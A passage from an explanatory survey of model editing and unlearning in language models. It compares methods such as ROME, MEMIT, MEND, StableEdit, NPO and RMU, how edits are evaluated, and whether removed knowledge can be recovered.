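MEND starts from the adjustment that ordinary fine-tuning would make after training once on the question and the new answer. That adjustment tends to be too blunt, so MEND's networks make it more precise. For each token, the adjustment to a weight matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so the networks need to read only that column and row and return a new pair. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, that means reading 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

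The networks are trained on example edits, each paired with a reworded question, such as "Who is the UK PM?", and an unrelated one, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. Training penalises the networks if the edited model gets the reworded question wrong or changes its answer to the unrelated one. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. Using MEND therefore requires the model's weights and a set of example edits, but not the original training data. Mitchell and colleagues also tried mixing the original data into ordinary fine-tuning, which protected unrelated answers better but still did not carry the correction over to reworded questions.

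MEND's successors must handle long sequences of edits, where each edit changes the model that the next one acts on. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined RLEdit and UltraEdit, two recent editors that work well over such sequences. RLEdit uses a trained network, as MEND does, while UltraEdit calculates its changes directly. Both track the running average and spread of the vectors they have processed, and use them to put each new edit on the same scale as the earlier ones.

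When Ma and colleagues removed this rescaling, performance collapsed. They also found that edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the editor had already made those in the first half, although the earlier edits might have interfered. They suggest that a longer history gives better estimates of the average and the variation, which keeps later changes small and nearly at right angles to one another. The proof assumes that the model drifts less and less as editing continues, which they could check only indirectly.

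### Fine-tuning as an editing method

An editor could also fine-tune the model on the new fact. For years researchers used this mainly as a weak baseline. A model trained on one example tends to overfit to it, and may then give the new answer to questions about neighbouring subjects. An early sign that this judgement was too harsh came in 2022, when plain fine-tuning did better than both ROME and MEND at inserting 10,000 facts in the MEMIT experiments.

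Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier experiments had used fine-tuning badly. Researchers had trained the model on one fact at a time until it was fully learned, without returning to earlier facts, and the model lost much of each group of facts while learning the next. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times and makes small adjustments on each pass. When the model was trained this way, it improved on all the groups together.

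Changing only the order raised one method's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 75% to nearly 100% for 1,000 facts. Two other fine-tuning methods, one that trained only on the last token of each answer and one that allowed very few weights to change, still failed almost completely, so the order was not the only problem with earlier practice. Yang and colleagues also averaged the adjustments over several facts at a time, which did less damage to the model's general abilities, and limited the training to a small part of one layer. They used the resulting method to insert 100,000 facts into a model with 72 billion weights.

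The method needs neither $C$ nor a trained editing network, and it runs in a standard fine-tuning program. That matters for the argument that weights are enough, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can edit facts in it without learning a specialised algorithm. But they have to keep a list of their corrections and fine-tune on the whole list again, either each time they add one or after they have collected a batch.

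Most of this work deals with facts that fit into one short sentence. A newspaper updating its model after a change of government would more likely have an article that mentions the new prime minister, several ministers and the date. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, edit models with such passages. A copy of the original model acts as a teacher, with the passage included in its input. The edited model learns to give the same answers without the passage. It trains on answers it writes itself, but at first these often contain none of the new facts. The teacher therefore supplies the next word whenever it gives that word a high probability and the edited model gives it a low one.

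### Whether the location matters

ROME's developers edited the layer that causal tracing identified, and on average their edits worked best near that layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, they measured how strongly tracing linked the fact to each of several layers, and they edited the fact at each of those layers.

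Edits did not work better in the layers that tracing picked out, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. The correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

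ROME made the model give the new answer almost every time at every layer except the last, so success by this measure varied too little for tracing to predict much. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, when they replaced ROME with MEMIT or fine-tuning, and when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy prompts as tracing, which nobody would do in practice, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

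They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so changing one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this for others to test, and noted that it fits poorly with evidence that a model's layers cannot simply be swapped.

They conclude that tracing was still of some use, since it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But where a model carries a fact while answering may be a different question from where an editor should change it.

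*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) comes closest to a reply, arguing that tracing finds the wrong part of the process. According to the paper, some parts of a model look up a subject's attributes, and later parts extract the answer and pass it on. Tracing leads editors to the extraction stage, but edits to the lookup stage are more robust. In a comparison, edits guided by tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. Unguided edits did too, which makes it harder to say that tracing caused the problem.

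More recent results suggest that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied changes to activations and found that the best possible edit at a randomly chosen place could be as effective as adjusting the whole model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at 160 different places, five in each of its 32 layers, and could insert new facts at nearly all of them. But edits in early layers carried over best to reworded questions, while edits in later layers did the least harm to the model's other abilities. They found the best place for each model by trying them all, and it was in layer 22 for Llama and layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

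This partly supports the view that modifiable weights are enough for openness, because people can edit a model without understanding it or asking its developer where facts are stored. But if Hase and colleagues are right about overriding, an edit may leave the old fact in place and add something that outweighs it, which supports the comparison with patching a compiled program.

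## Whether rewritten facts hold up

An edit that only outweighs the old fact could be good enough if the model gives the new answer whenever the fact matters and the edit causes no other problems. Tests of editing algorithms gave nearly perfect results for several years, but the results became much worse in 2025, when researchers began letting edited models write answers as they would for a user.

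### Four measures

Suppose a model cannot correctly answer whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and an editor changes its weights to add the answer, Horacio Coppola. Researchers usually judge such an edit by four measures.

| Measure | Question for the edited model | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Name Coppola |
| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Name Coppola again |
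| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | Answer as it did before the edit |
| Portability | Where was Grete Stern's husband born? | Name Coppola's birthplace, if it knows it |

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the first three questions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The fourth, portability, follows the same pattern, but they left it out because they were studying recall, not reasoning. Ma and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

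Locality is the hardest of these to score. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define it as the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers exactly as the original did, so an unedited model would score 100%. Many tests instead count answers that match a stored correct one, such as 1859 for the clock tower question, so a model can lose points for facts it didn't know before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) gives two accuracy scores for an unedited Llama 3 8B on the same half of a test set, 0% by one measure and 81.2% by another. A locality score therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

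### Tests that supplied part of the answer

A language model normally adds each token it writes to its input before choosing the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Many tests of editing used a shortcut called teacher forcing, in which the researcher supplies the correct answer along with the question, and the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it.

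In the Stern example, a model generating freely might begin its answer with "Hans". Under teacher forcing, it still receives "Horacio" before predicting the next word. If it then predicts "Coppola", it gets credit for half the answer, although a user would have seen a wrong name. The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, and they asked the question in exactly the words used for the edit, without the instructions that often come before a question in real use.

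Yang and colleagues tested edits under different conditions. They built a test set of 19,249 questions, called QAEdit, from three existing question-answering datasets. They put instructions before each question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the answer. They tried six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, making each edit on a fresh copy of the original model.

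Average reliability on QAEdit was about 96% under the old procedure and 39% under the realistic one. Scores also fell on two older test sets, to 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's questions were not the main cause of the drop.

The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the average for Llama 2, and results varied widely between methods. GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory, scored only 1.2%, while plain fine-tuning reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%. Without GRACE and WISE, another method with a separate memory, the average for Llama 2 would be 52%. That is still far below 96%, but it is a better guide to what happens when someone changes the model's own weights.

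Letting the models finish their answers lowered most scores more than removing teacher forcing did. When Llama 3 received instructions with each question, ROME's reliability fell from 93.0% to 85.1% without teacher forcing. In a separate comparison, scored by the judge model, it fell from 78.3% to 55.6% once the answer no longer ended at the right length. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An application could easily cut off the repetition, but a contradiction is more serious because the user cannot tell which part to believe.

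The scoring method affects results even for an unedited model. Ma and colleagues matched predicted tokens against the expected answer and gave an unedited Llama 3 8B a reliability of 36.8% on ZsRE. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the same model write freely, had a judge model mark the answers, and got 2.8% on a sample of 1,000 questions. Most of the higher score was probably partial credit, since the model had not yet learned any of the new facts.

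### Whether a model uses the new fact

After someone edits a model to correct the British prime minister's name to Andy Burnham, the model should also correctly answer "Where was the British prime minister born?" To do so, it has to combine the edited fact with what it learned about Burnham in training. MQuAKE, a 2023 test set, consists of such multi-step questions, and researchers have since published a corrected version, MQuAKE-Remastered.

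In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) used the corrected version to edit a long series of facts into Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the model after the last edit. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% for reliability under teacher forcing and 60.4% when the model wrote freely. It scored 7.9% on the multi-step questions.

GLIME, the paper's own method, scored 83.0% for reliability in free writing and 18.4% on the multi-step questions. It fine-tunes the model on each new fact while repeating a few earlier edits, and keeps each change at right angles to the earlier ones. It also trains the model on a public collection of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts, to stop it from becoming too specialised in the edited sentences.

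When Jung and colleagues left out this last ingredient, reliability hardly changed, at 82.6%, and the model still answered 74.5% of reworded questions correctly. But its score on multiple-choice questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Each question offered the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and an "uncertain" option, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The model must have chosen wrong options more often than chance or stopped answering in the required form.

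Results like these led many researchers to think that edited facts stay isolated. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, attribute much of the problem to the tests. In most of them, the model had to complete a sentence, such as one about the position held by a certain man's father, and give the position as the very next words, so it had no chance to work out who the father was first.

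Ye and colleagues instead asked edited chat models multi-step questions as a user would. They had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 5, converted the scores to a 100-point scale, and checked the judge against human ratings. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 for factual accuracy after ROME edits and 6.4 without them. The edited model usually stated the intermediate fact before answering, much as the unedited model did with other questions. It got full marks in 56.7% of cases and zero in 24.2%, so it tended either to use the new fact properly or to ignore it.

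MEMIT scored higher on more capable models, from 47 on the weakest of four to 60.8 on the strongest. Algorithms from 2022 have therefore become more useful without anyone improving them, because newer models are better at combining facts. This supports the view that modifiable weights are enough, since anyone who downloads a better model also gets that ability.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 18.4% for GLIME. Jung and colleagues tested their models after a long series of edits. Ye and colleagues very likely did not, because their ROME-edited models still wrote fluently, and other studies suggest that models lose fluency after a long series of ROME edits.

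Reasoning can also undo an edit. Ren and colleagues edited a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The model sometimes produced the new answer at first and then reasoned its way back to the old one, or made up a plausible explanation. After a single edit with ROME, the model scored 36% for reliability and 18% for portability.

An edited model can also give the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. When Ye and colleagues asked models edited with MEMIT other questions about the same subject, the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. For example, after an edit that makes Andy Burnham the prime minister of the United Kingdom, a model might rate "Andy Burnham" as more likely than "London" when asked for the country's capital. The effect was much smaller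 for questions about the same relation but a different subject, such as the prime minister of Canada, at 18% to 21% compared with 10% to 16% before editing.

MEMIT is prone to this fault because its keys represent subjects rather than questions. A locality test with questions about London clock towers would miss it after an edit about Grete Stern. But Ye and colleagues measured the leak with sentence completion, a format they criticise elsewhere, so the models might do better in conversation. They also traced part of the leak to the step size used in the search for the new value, which most later methods had copied from ROME and MEMIT. The steps are so large that the search ends far outside the normal range. When they made the steps 50 times smaller, plain MEMIT did better than MEMIT-LTI, a version with extra constraints meant to prevent such leaks.

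### Damage from many edits

By 2024 researchers had found that existing algorithms preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits. Newer results for those algorithms are similar. When Ren and colleagues tested their edited reasoning model on mathematics, 10 edits with ROME lowered its score by an average of 2.74 points, and 100 edits removed nearly all its ability. Ten edits with MEND reduced its score to zero.

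Edited facts also disappear as more edits are made. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and found that average reliability in realistic tests fell to about 10%. ROME and MEMIT kept at most 0.2% of their edits. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% on average, but afterward Llama 3 answered only 0.4% of unrelated questions correctly. In a smaller experiment, they used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five batches, and the model lost the first batch as they added the others.

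Newer methods such as AlphaEdit and GLIME do far less damage than MEMIT. Jung and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B several general tests after their series of edits. On ARC, a set of science questions, the unedited model scored 80.2%. It scored 24.4% after MEMIT and 77.2% after either AlphaEdit or GLIME. On a test of following instructions, the unedited model scored 53.2%, compared with 18.4% after MEMIT, 48.1% after AlphaEdit and 48.6% after GLIME. In a longer run, AlphaEdit failed sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME was still fairly stable at 5,000, where the experiment ended.

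### Theoretical limits and long-run stability

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning seem to contradict each other. Ren and colleagues argue that changing weights damages a model's core abilities, largely regardless of the editing algorithm. Ma and colleagues argue that an editor can stay stable through hundreds of thousands of edits if it keeps rescaling its changes.

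Ren and colleagues start from the activations that a layer produces for many different texts. These vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For $n$ samples, a number $\sigma_k$ measures the normal variation in direction $k$. If an edit shifts the activation by $c_k$ in that direction, the size of the shift relative to normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

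A small $\sigma_k$ makes this ratio large. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest $\sigma_k$ is 194.1 and the smallest is 0.00000338, so relative to normal variation, the same shift is about 57 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish that the weak directions matter to the model, so Ren and colleagues checked whether the typical size of $R_k$ correlated with the success of the edits. Larger distortions went with less reliable edits for MEMIT (a correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the correlation for AlphaEdit (−0.20) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The theory therefore fits MEMIT and ROME, which collapse, better than it fits AlphaEdit, which mostly does not. In the same study, AlphaEdit left the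 reasoning model's mathematical ability almost intact after 100 edits. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and do not rule out better methods of changing weights.

Ma and colleagues built rescaling into a new editor, StableEdit. It first makes a few thousand warm-up edits so that its running averages are reliable before the real edits begin. It also accounts for how the numbers it rescales vary together, whereas UltraEdit treats each one separately.

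After 20,000 edits from ZsRE, Llama 3 8B scored 90.6% for reliability and 88.4% for generalisation. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to the database Wikidata, it scored 72.4% and 66.9%. Further runs reached 2 million edits without a collapse. On five standard tests of language understanding, the model stayed close to its original scores for 30,000 edits. Multi-step questions remained difficult, with four models scoring between 35% and 38% after about 17,000 edits, compared with 22% to 30% before editing.

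Four of these studies tested AlphaEdit, so comparing them can show how much the results depend on the test. Every row below gives results on ZsRE for a version of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| Study | Number of edits | Scoring | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Jung and colleagues | 743 | Teacher forcing | 88.2% | 38.4% |
| Jung and colleagues | 743 | Free writing | 53.8% | 18.7% |
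| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | Free writing, judge model | 18.7% | 6.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | Whole test set | Free writing, judge model | 69.5% | 8.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | Matching tokens | 86.1% | 26.3% |

The number of edits cannot explain this spread, because reliability is lowest after 1,000 edits and nearly highest after 20,000. The two rows from Jung and colleagues come from the same edited model, so their 34-point gap is due to scoring alone. Other settings must matter too, and Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit sensitive to them.

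The two papers mostly test different things. Ren and colleagues let models write freely but did not test RLEdit, UltraEdit or StableEdit. Ma and colleagues tested all three by matching tokens, and acknowledge that this may not capture an edit's real effects. The papers disagree about whether the choice of algorithm matters much, and Ma and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. With the same model and the same 20,000 edits, MEMIT scored 0.1% and StableEdit 90.6%, a difference too large for generous scoring to explain.

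The locality scores are harder to accept. After 500,000 edits, Llama 3's score on unrelated questions had risen from 38.9% to 53.8%. On FEVER, where the model judges whether claims are true, it rose from 0.3% to 69.2% after 20,000 edits. If the edits had left unrelated answers alone, these scores would have stayed the same. The edits probably taught the model what form of answer the test expected. That may be useful, but it means many answers to supposedly unrelated questions changed.

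### Longer passages and a second round of training

ROME and MEMIT change the model's output at a single token, which works for a name but not for a proof or a news article. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that divides a passage into segments, finds a new value at the token just before each segment, and writes all the values into the weights together. The earlier method cut the passage at fixed lengths, which could separate a mathematical condition from its conclusion. AnyEdit++ cuts where the next token is hardest for the model to predict, which is often where a new idea begins. Its segments are less alike, with an average similarity of 0.51 instead of 0.59, so edits to one should interfere less with the others. Tian and colleagues report better results than the earlier method on mathematics, code and stories.

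EtCon, by Li and colleagues, adds a second stage of training to address the gap between teacher forcing and free writing. The first stage fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers and limits how far each edit can move the model. It trains on the model's own reasoning about the question, with the new answer put at the end. In the second stage, the model writes several complete answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Answers score higher if they are correct, in the right format, free of extra text and consistent with the reasoning before them.

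After 1,000 sequential edits with one method, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 69.4% of the edited questions from ZsRE and 75.1% of those from QAEdit in realistic tests. None of the five other methods tested on this model reached 16% on either dataset. Locality fell by about four points on both.

Li and colleagues also added the second stage to other methods, using Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning rose from 16.6% to 62.9%, and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. The unedited model rose only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the second stage could not have supplied most of the facts by itself. The earlier edits had evidently put something into the weights that did not appear in ordinary writing. Shorter answers may explain part of the improvement, since the scoring discourages the rambling that Yang and colleagues counted as failure.

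Both stages of EtCon involve training, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to ROME's single calculation. Someone using it needs the weights, a list of corrections and a way to grade the answers, but none of the developer's original data.

### What an editor can rely on

A newspaper can reasonably try to correct the prime minister's name in its own copy of a model. Any one attempt may fail, since even the best results for single edits in realistic tests on QAEdit ranged from 56% to 69%, depending on the model. But the newspaper can keep the original file, test the edited copy and start again if the answers are wrong. In a recent chat model, the correction has a fair chance of carrying over to questions that depend on it. The newspaper can also add the most important consequences as separate edits, such as that Burnham is no longer mayor of Greater Manchester.

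A method like EtCon can now make a thousand corrections, but it requires further training, and perhaps a quarter to two fifths of the corrections fail. That failure rate may be tolerable for a quiz application, but not for a hospital's drug doses. StableEdit might keep a model up to date through hundreds of thousands of changes, but nobody should depend on this until someone has tested the edited model in free writing. For a large and changing body of facts, supplying the facts from outside the model is safer for now. A simple retrieval system did better than every method of changing weights that Ren and colleagues tested.

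The freedom to modify software has never guaranteed that every change will work. But a programmer who changes a line of source code can read the surrounding code to see what else depends on it, while someone who edits weights can only check by asking the model more questions. Those questions should start with the subject of the edit, where MEMIT's errors were most common.

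## Removing knowledge from the weights

Correcting a prime minister's name in a model means replacing the wrong answer with the right one, but there is usually no replacement when the aim is to make the model forget a patient's records, a novel or the details of a cyberattack. Whoever removes the knowledge also has to decide what counts as forgetting, because a model can stop mentioning information that is still in its weights.

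### What a request to forget asks for

The weakest aim of removal is that the model does not state the information in ordinary use. A stricter aim is that nobody can get the model to state it, whether by clever questioning or by altering a downloaded copy. The strictest is that the model is the same as if its developer had never trained it on the material.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the strictest aim exactly. It divides the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, which the model should lose, and a retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. Training is partly random, so a training procedure $A$ would give slightly different weights each time it ran on $D_r$. Unlearning is exact if the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as $A(D_r)$. Retraining on $D_r$ meets this definition automatically, but a training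 run for Olmo 3 costs $2.75 million, so nobody will retrain it to remove one patient's data.

A privacy request nevertheless calls for something close to this. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for diagnosing a disease. An outsider who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats a word of the record.

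How much a developer must remove to resolve a copyright complaint depends on what the author objects to. An author who objects to the model reproducing passages should be satisfied once nobody can get it to do so. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists reducing word-for-word reproduction as one purpose researchers have used unlearning for. An author who objects to the training itself would want the model to be as if it had never been trained on the book.

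For safety, the aim is that nobody can get the dangerous knowledge out. A developer worried about biological weapons has to consider determined users, who, with an open-weight model, include people who can train it further. Which documents taught the model about such weapons matters less to the developer, who may not know anyway, since Xu and colleagues point out that a capability can come from records nobody has identified.

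### Raising the loss on one set and not the other

Most methods take the finished weights and train them a little more, so that the forget set becomes less likely. They measure this by the loss, $\ell(x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$, which is small when a model with weights $\theta$ finds the text $x$ likely. Xu and colleagues write the usual objective, with slightly different symbols, as

$$J(\theta') = \lambda_f L_f(\theta') + \lambda_r L_r(\theta') + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta',\theta)$$

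Training adjusts the weights to new values $\theta'$ that make $J$ small. The term $L_f$ falls as the model forgets, $L_r$ is the average loss on the retain set, and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The other symbols are coefficients that set how much each term counts.

The simplest choice for $L_f$ reverses ordinary training:

$$L_f(\theta') = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\ell(x;\theta')$$

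Raising the loss on the unwanted text is called gradient ascent when used alone and gradient difference when combined with the retain term. The loss has no upper limit. Cutting a word's probability from one half to one in a thousand raises its loss from 0.7 to 6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion raises it to 20.7. Training therefore keeps increasing the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages the rest of the model.

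*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement, NPO, adapted from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO has only the worse answers, which are the texts in the forget set. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the new weights give to $x$, divided by the probability that the original weights gave it. The loss is then

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\log\left(1 + r(x)^{\beta}\right)$$

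This cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes on each text in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with the strength multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,r(x)^{\beta}}{1 + r(x)^{\beta}}$$

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, and a passage has 100 tokens. Once each token is half as likely as it was, $r$ is $2^{-100}$ and the multiplier is about 0.002, so NPO has almost stopped lowering the passage's probability. The multiplier shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

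NPO still needs a retain term in practice. In experiments that Xu and colleagues review, increasing this term's weight improved both forgetting and general performance up to a point. Beyond that, it began to preserve the material the model was supposed to forget.

### Scrambling a topic's representation

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's activations instead of its output. The paper also introduced a widely used set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, so researchers can use them to test for such knowledge without publishing it.

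Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when a model with weights $\theta$ reads $x$. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left\|h_{\theta'}(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left\|h_{\theta'}(x) - h_{\theta}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The first term drives the activations for the unwanted topic towards a meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which makes it give wrong or nonsensical answers.

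An earlier version of RMU pushed the model in a more meaningful direction, computed by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. A random vector evidently works as well, which suggests that RMU succeeds by corrupting the input to later layers and doesn't need to make the model resemble a novice.

On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model did much worse on the two MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge being removed, virology and computer security. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which gave RMU little information for separating dangerous biology from ordinary virology.

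For biology, the forget set consisted of published research papers. Neither set had to be the data that Zephyr's developers had used, although outsiders may not be able to find suitable sets for every purpose.

### Damping a topic while the model runs

Steering can have a similar effect without changing the weights, if the software subtracts a topic's direction from the activations instead of adding it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explores a refinement that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features. The software then holds the unwanted topic's features at a fixed value. One reason for trying this was that RMU's changes to the weights are hard to interpret.

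Steering dampens knowledge without deleting it. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that such methods may suppress what users see while "leaving the underlying representation intact". The owner of a hosted model can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

A permanent change to the weights may also alter only the model's behaviour. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) edited a small share of a model's weights and reduced toxic output by up to 90% on one test and 49.2% on another. This reduction is useful to a company that wants a polite assistant, but it does not suggest that the model has forgotten anything.

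### MUSE's six tests

Lee and colleagues designed MUSE around what two groups want. People whose data a developer used for training want the model not to repeat their text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The developer wants the model to keep its other knowledge and to cope with removal requests that are large or come one after another. Developers cannot always wait to handle requests in batches, because European law sets a time limit for each.

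They tested eight methods on models with about 7 billion weights. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on two sets of BBC articles published after its release, then tried to remove one (the forget set) and keep the other (the retain set). They also fine-tuned another copy on the retain set alone to see how a model that had never seen the forget set would behave. The table gives some of the results. In every column except privacy, scores are out of 100 and measure how closely the model's words match the original text or the right answer.

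| Model | Repeats forgotten text | Answers questions about it | Privacy leakage | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
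| NPO held close to the original's outputs on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The model that was not trained on the forget set still scored 33.1 on questions about it, because it could guess some answers or had learned them from other data. A score of zero is therefore a bad sign, and gradient ascent reached it by destroying the model.

The privacy column comes from a test in which an outsider tries to tell the forgotten articles from similar ones that the model never saw. Lee and colleagues compare the outsider's success, measured as the area under a curve (AUC), with success against the model trained only on the retain set:

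$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Leakage is large and negative when the model still assigns the articles a suspiciously high probability, and large and positive when it assigns them a suspiciously low one. Either result reveals that the model was trained on the articles, so unlearning the forget set more aggressively can make privacy worse. Lee and colleagues wanted leakage between −5% and 5%, and on the news articles only gradient ascent came close.

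The fifth row shows why the aims need separate tests. NPO with training on the retain set almost stopped the model from copying the articles, but the model could still answer most of the questions about them. A newspaper that objected only to copying might accept this result if it disregarded the other columns, but a person named in the articles would have gained very little.

Methods did better at removing the Harry Potter books from another model. The second kind of NPO brought both copying and knowledge of the plot close to the levels of a model not trained on the books. But it also cut the model's score on a fan encyclopedia, which it was meant to preserve, to 44.6, compared with 74.5 for the untrained-on-the-books model. In tests on news, performance fell as the text to be removed grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and it also fell with each of four successive removal requests.

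These results date from 2024, and methods have improved since, but which one looks best still depends on the aim. Xu and colleagues describe a later comparison, OpenUnlearning, in which SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, beat RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorised text more strongly. When the score left out privacy, the ranking reversed in favour of gradient difference.

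### Whether removed knowledge comes back

MUSE tests models with direct questions. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) asked the WMDP questions both directly and in several more demanding ways, and recorded each model's highest score. They also used a language model to help write 100 questions in each field about safe topics close to the forbidden ones. Some of their biology results for Llama 3 8B are below.

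| Model | Direct questions | Most demanding questioning | Safe questions nearby | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 69.1% | not given | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |

RMU and SimNPO perform almost the same on direct questions. Under harder questioning, the SimNPO model recovered most of the lost score, while the RMU model stayed near chance. This may be partly because RMU had damaged that model so badly that little of its biology knowledge remained. But RMU also resisted harder questioning fairly well on Zephyr-7B, where the score rose only from 31.7% to 36.4% and MMLU barely fell. Even there, accuracy on related safe questions fell from 98% to 47%. No human expert checked the biology questions, but a few bad ones are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

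Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that ordinary conversation often brought back knowledge that models appeared to have forgotten, either when users asked the models to correct themselves or when earlier dialogue led up to the question. Stronger unlearning seemed to reduce this recovery, but often by making the models rigid rather than removing the knowledge.

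People who have the weights can do more than ask. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition of removal that covers them. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights should look no different from those of a model unlearned in the same way in a world where the year was 1949. In symbols, where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer, the mutual information must be zero:

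$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

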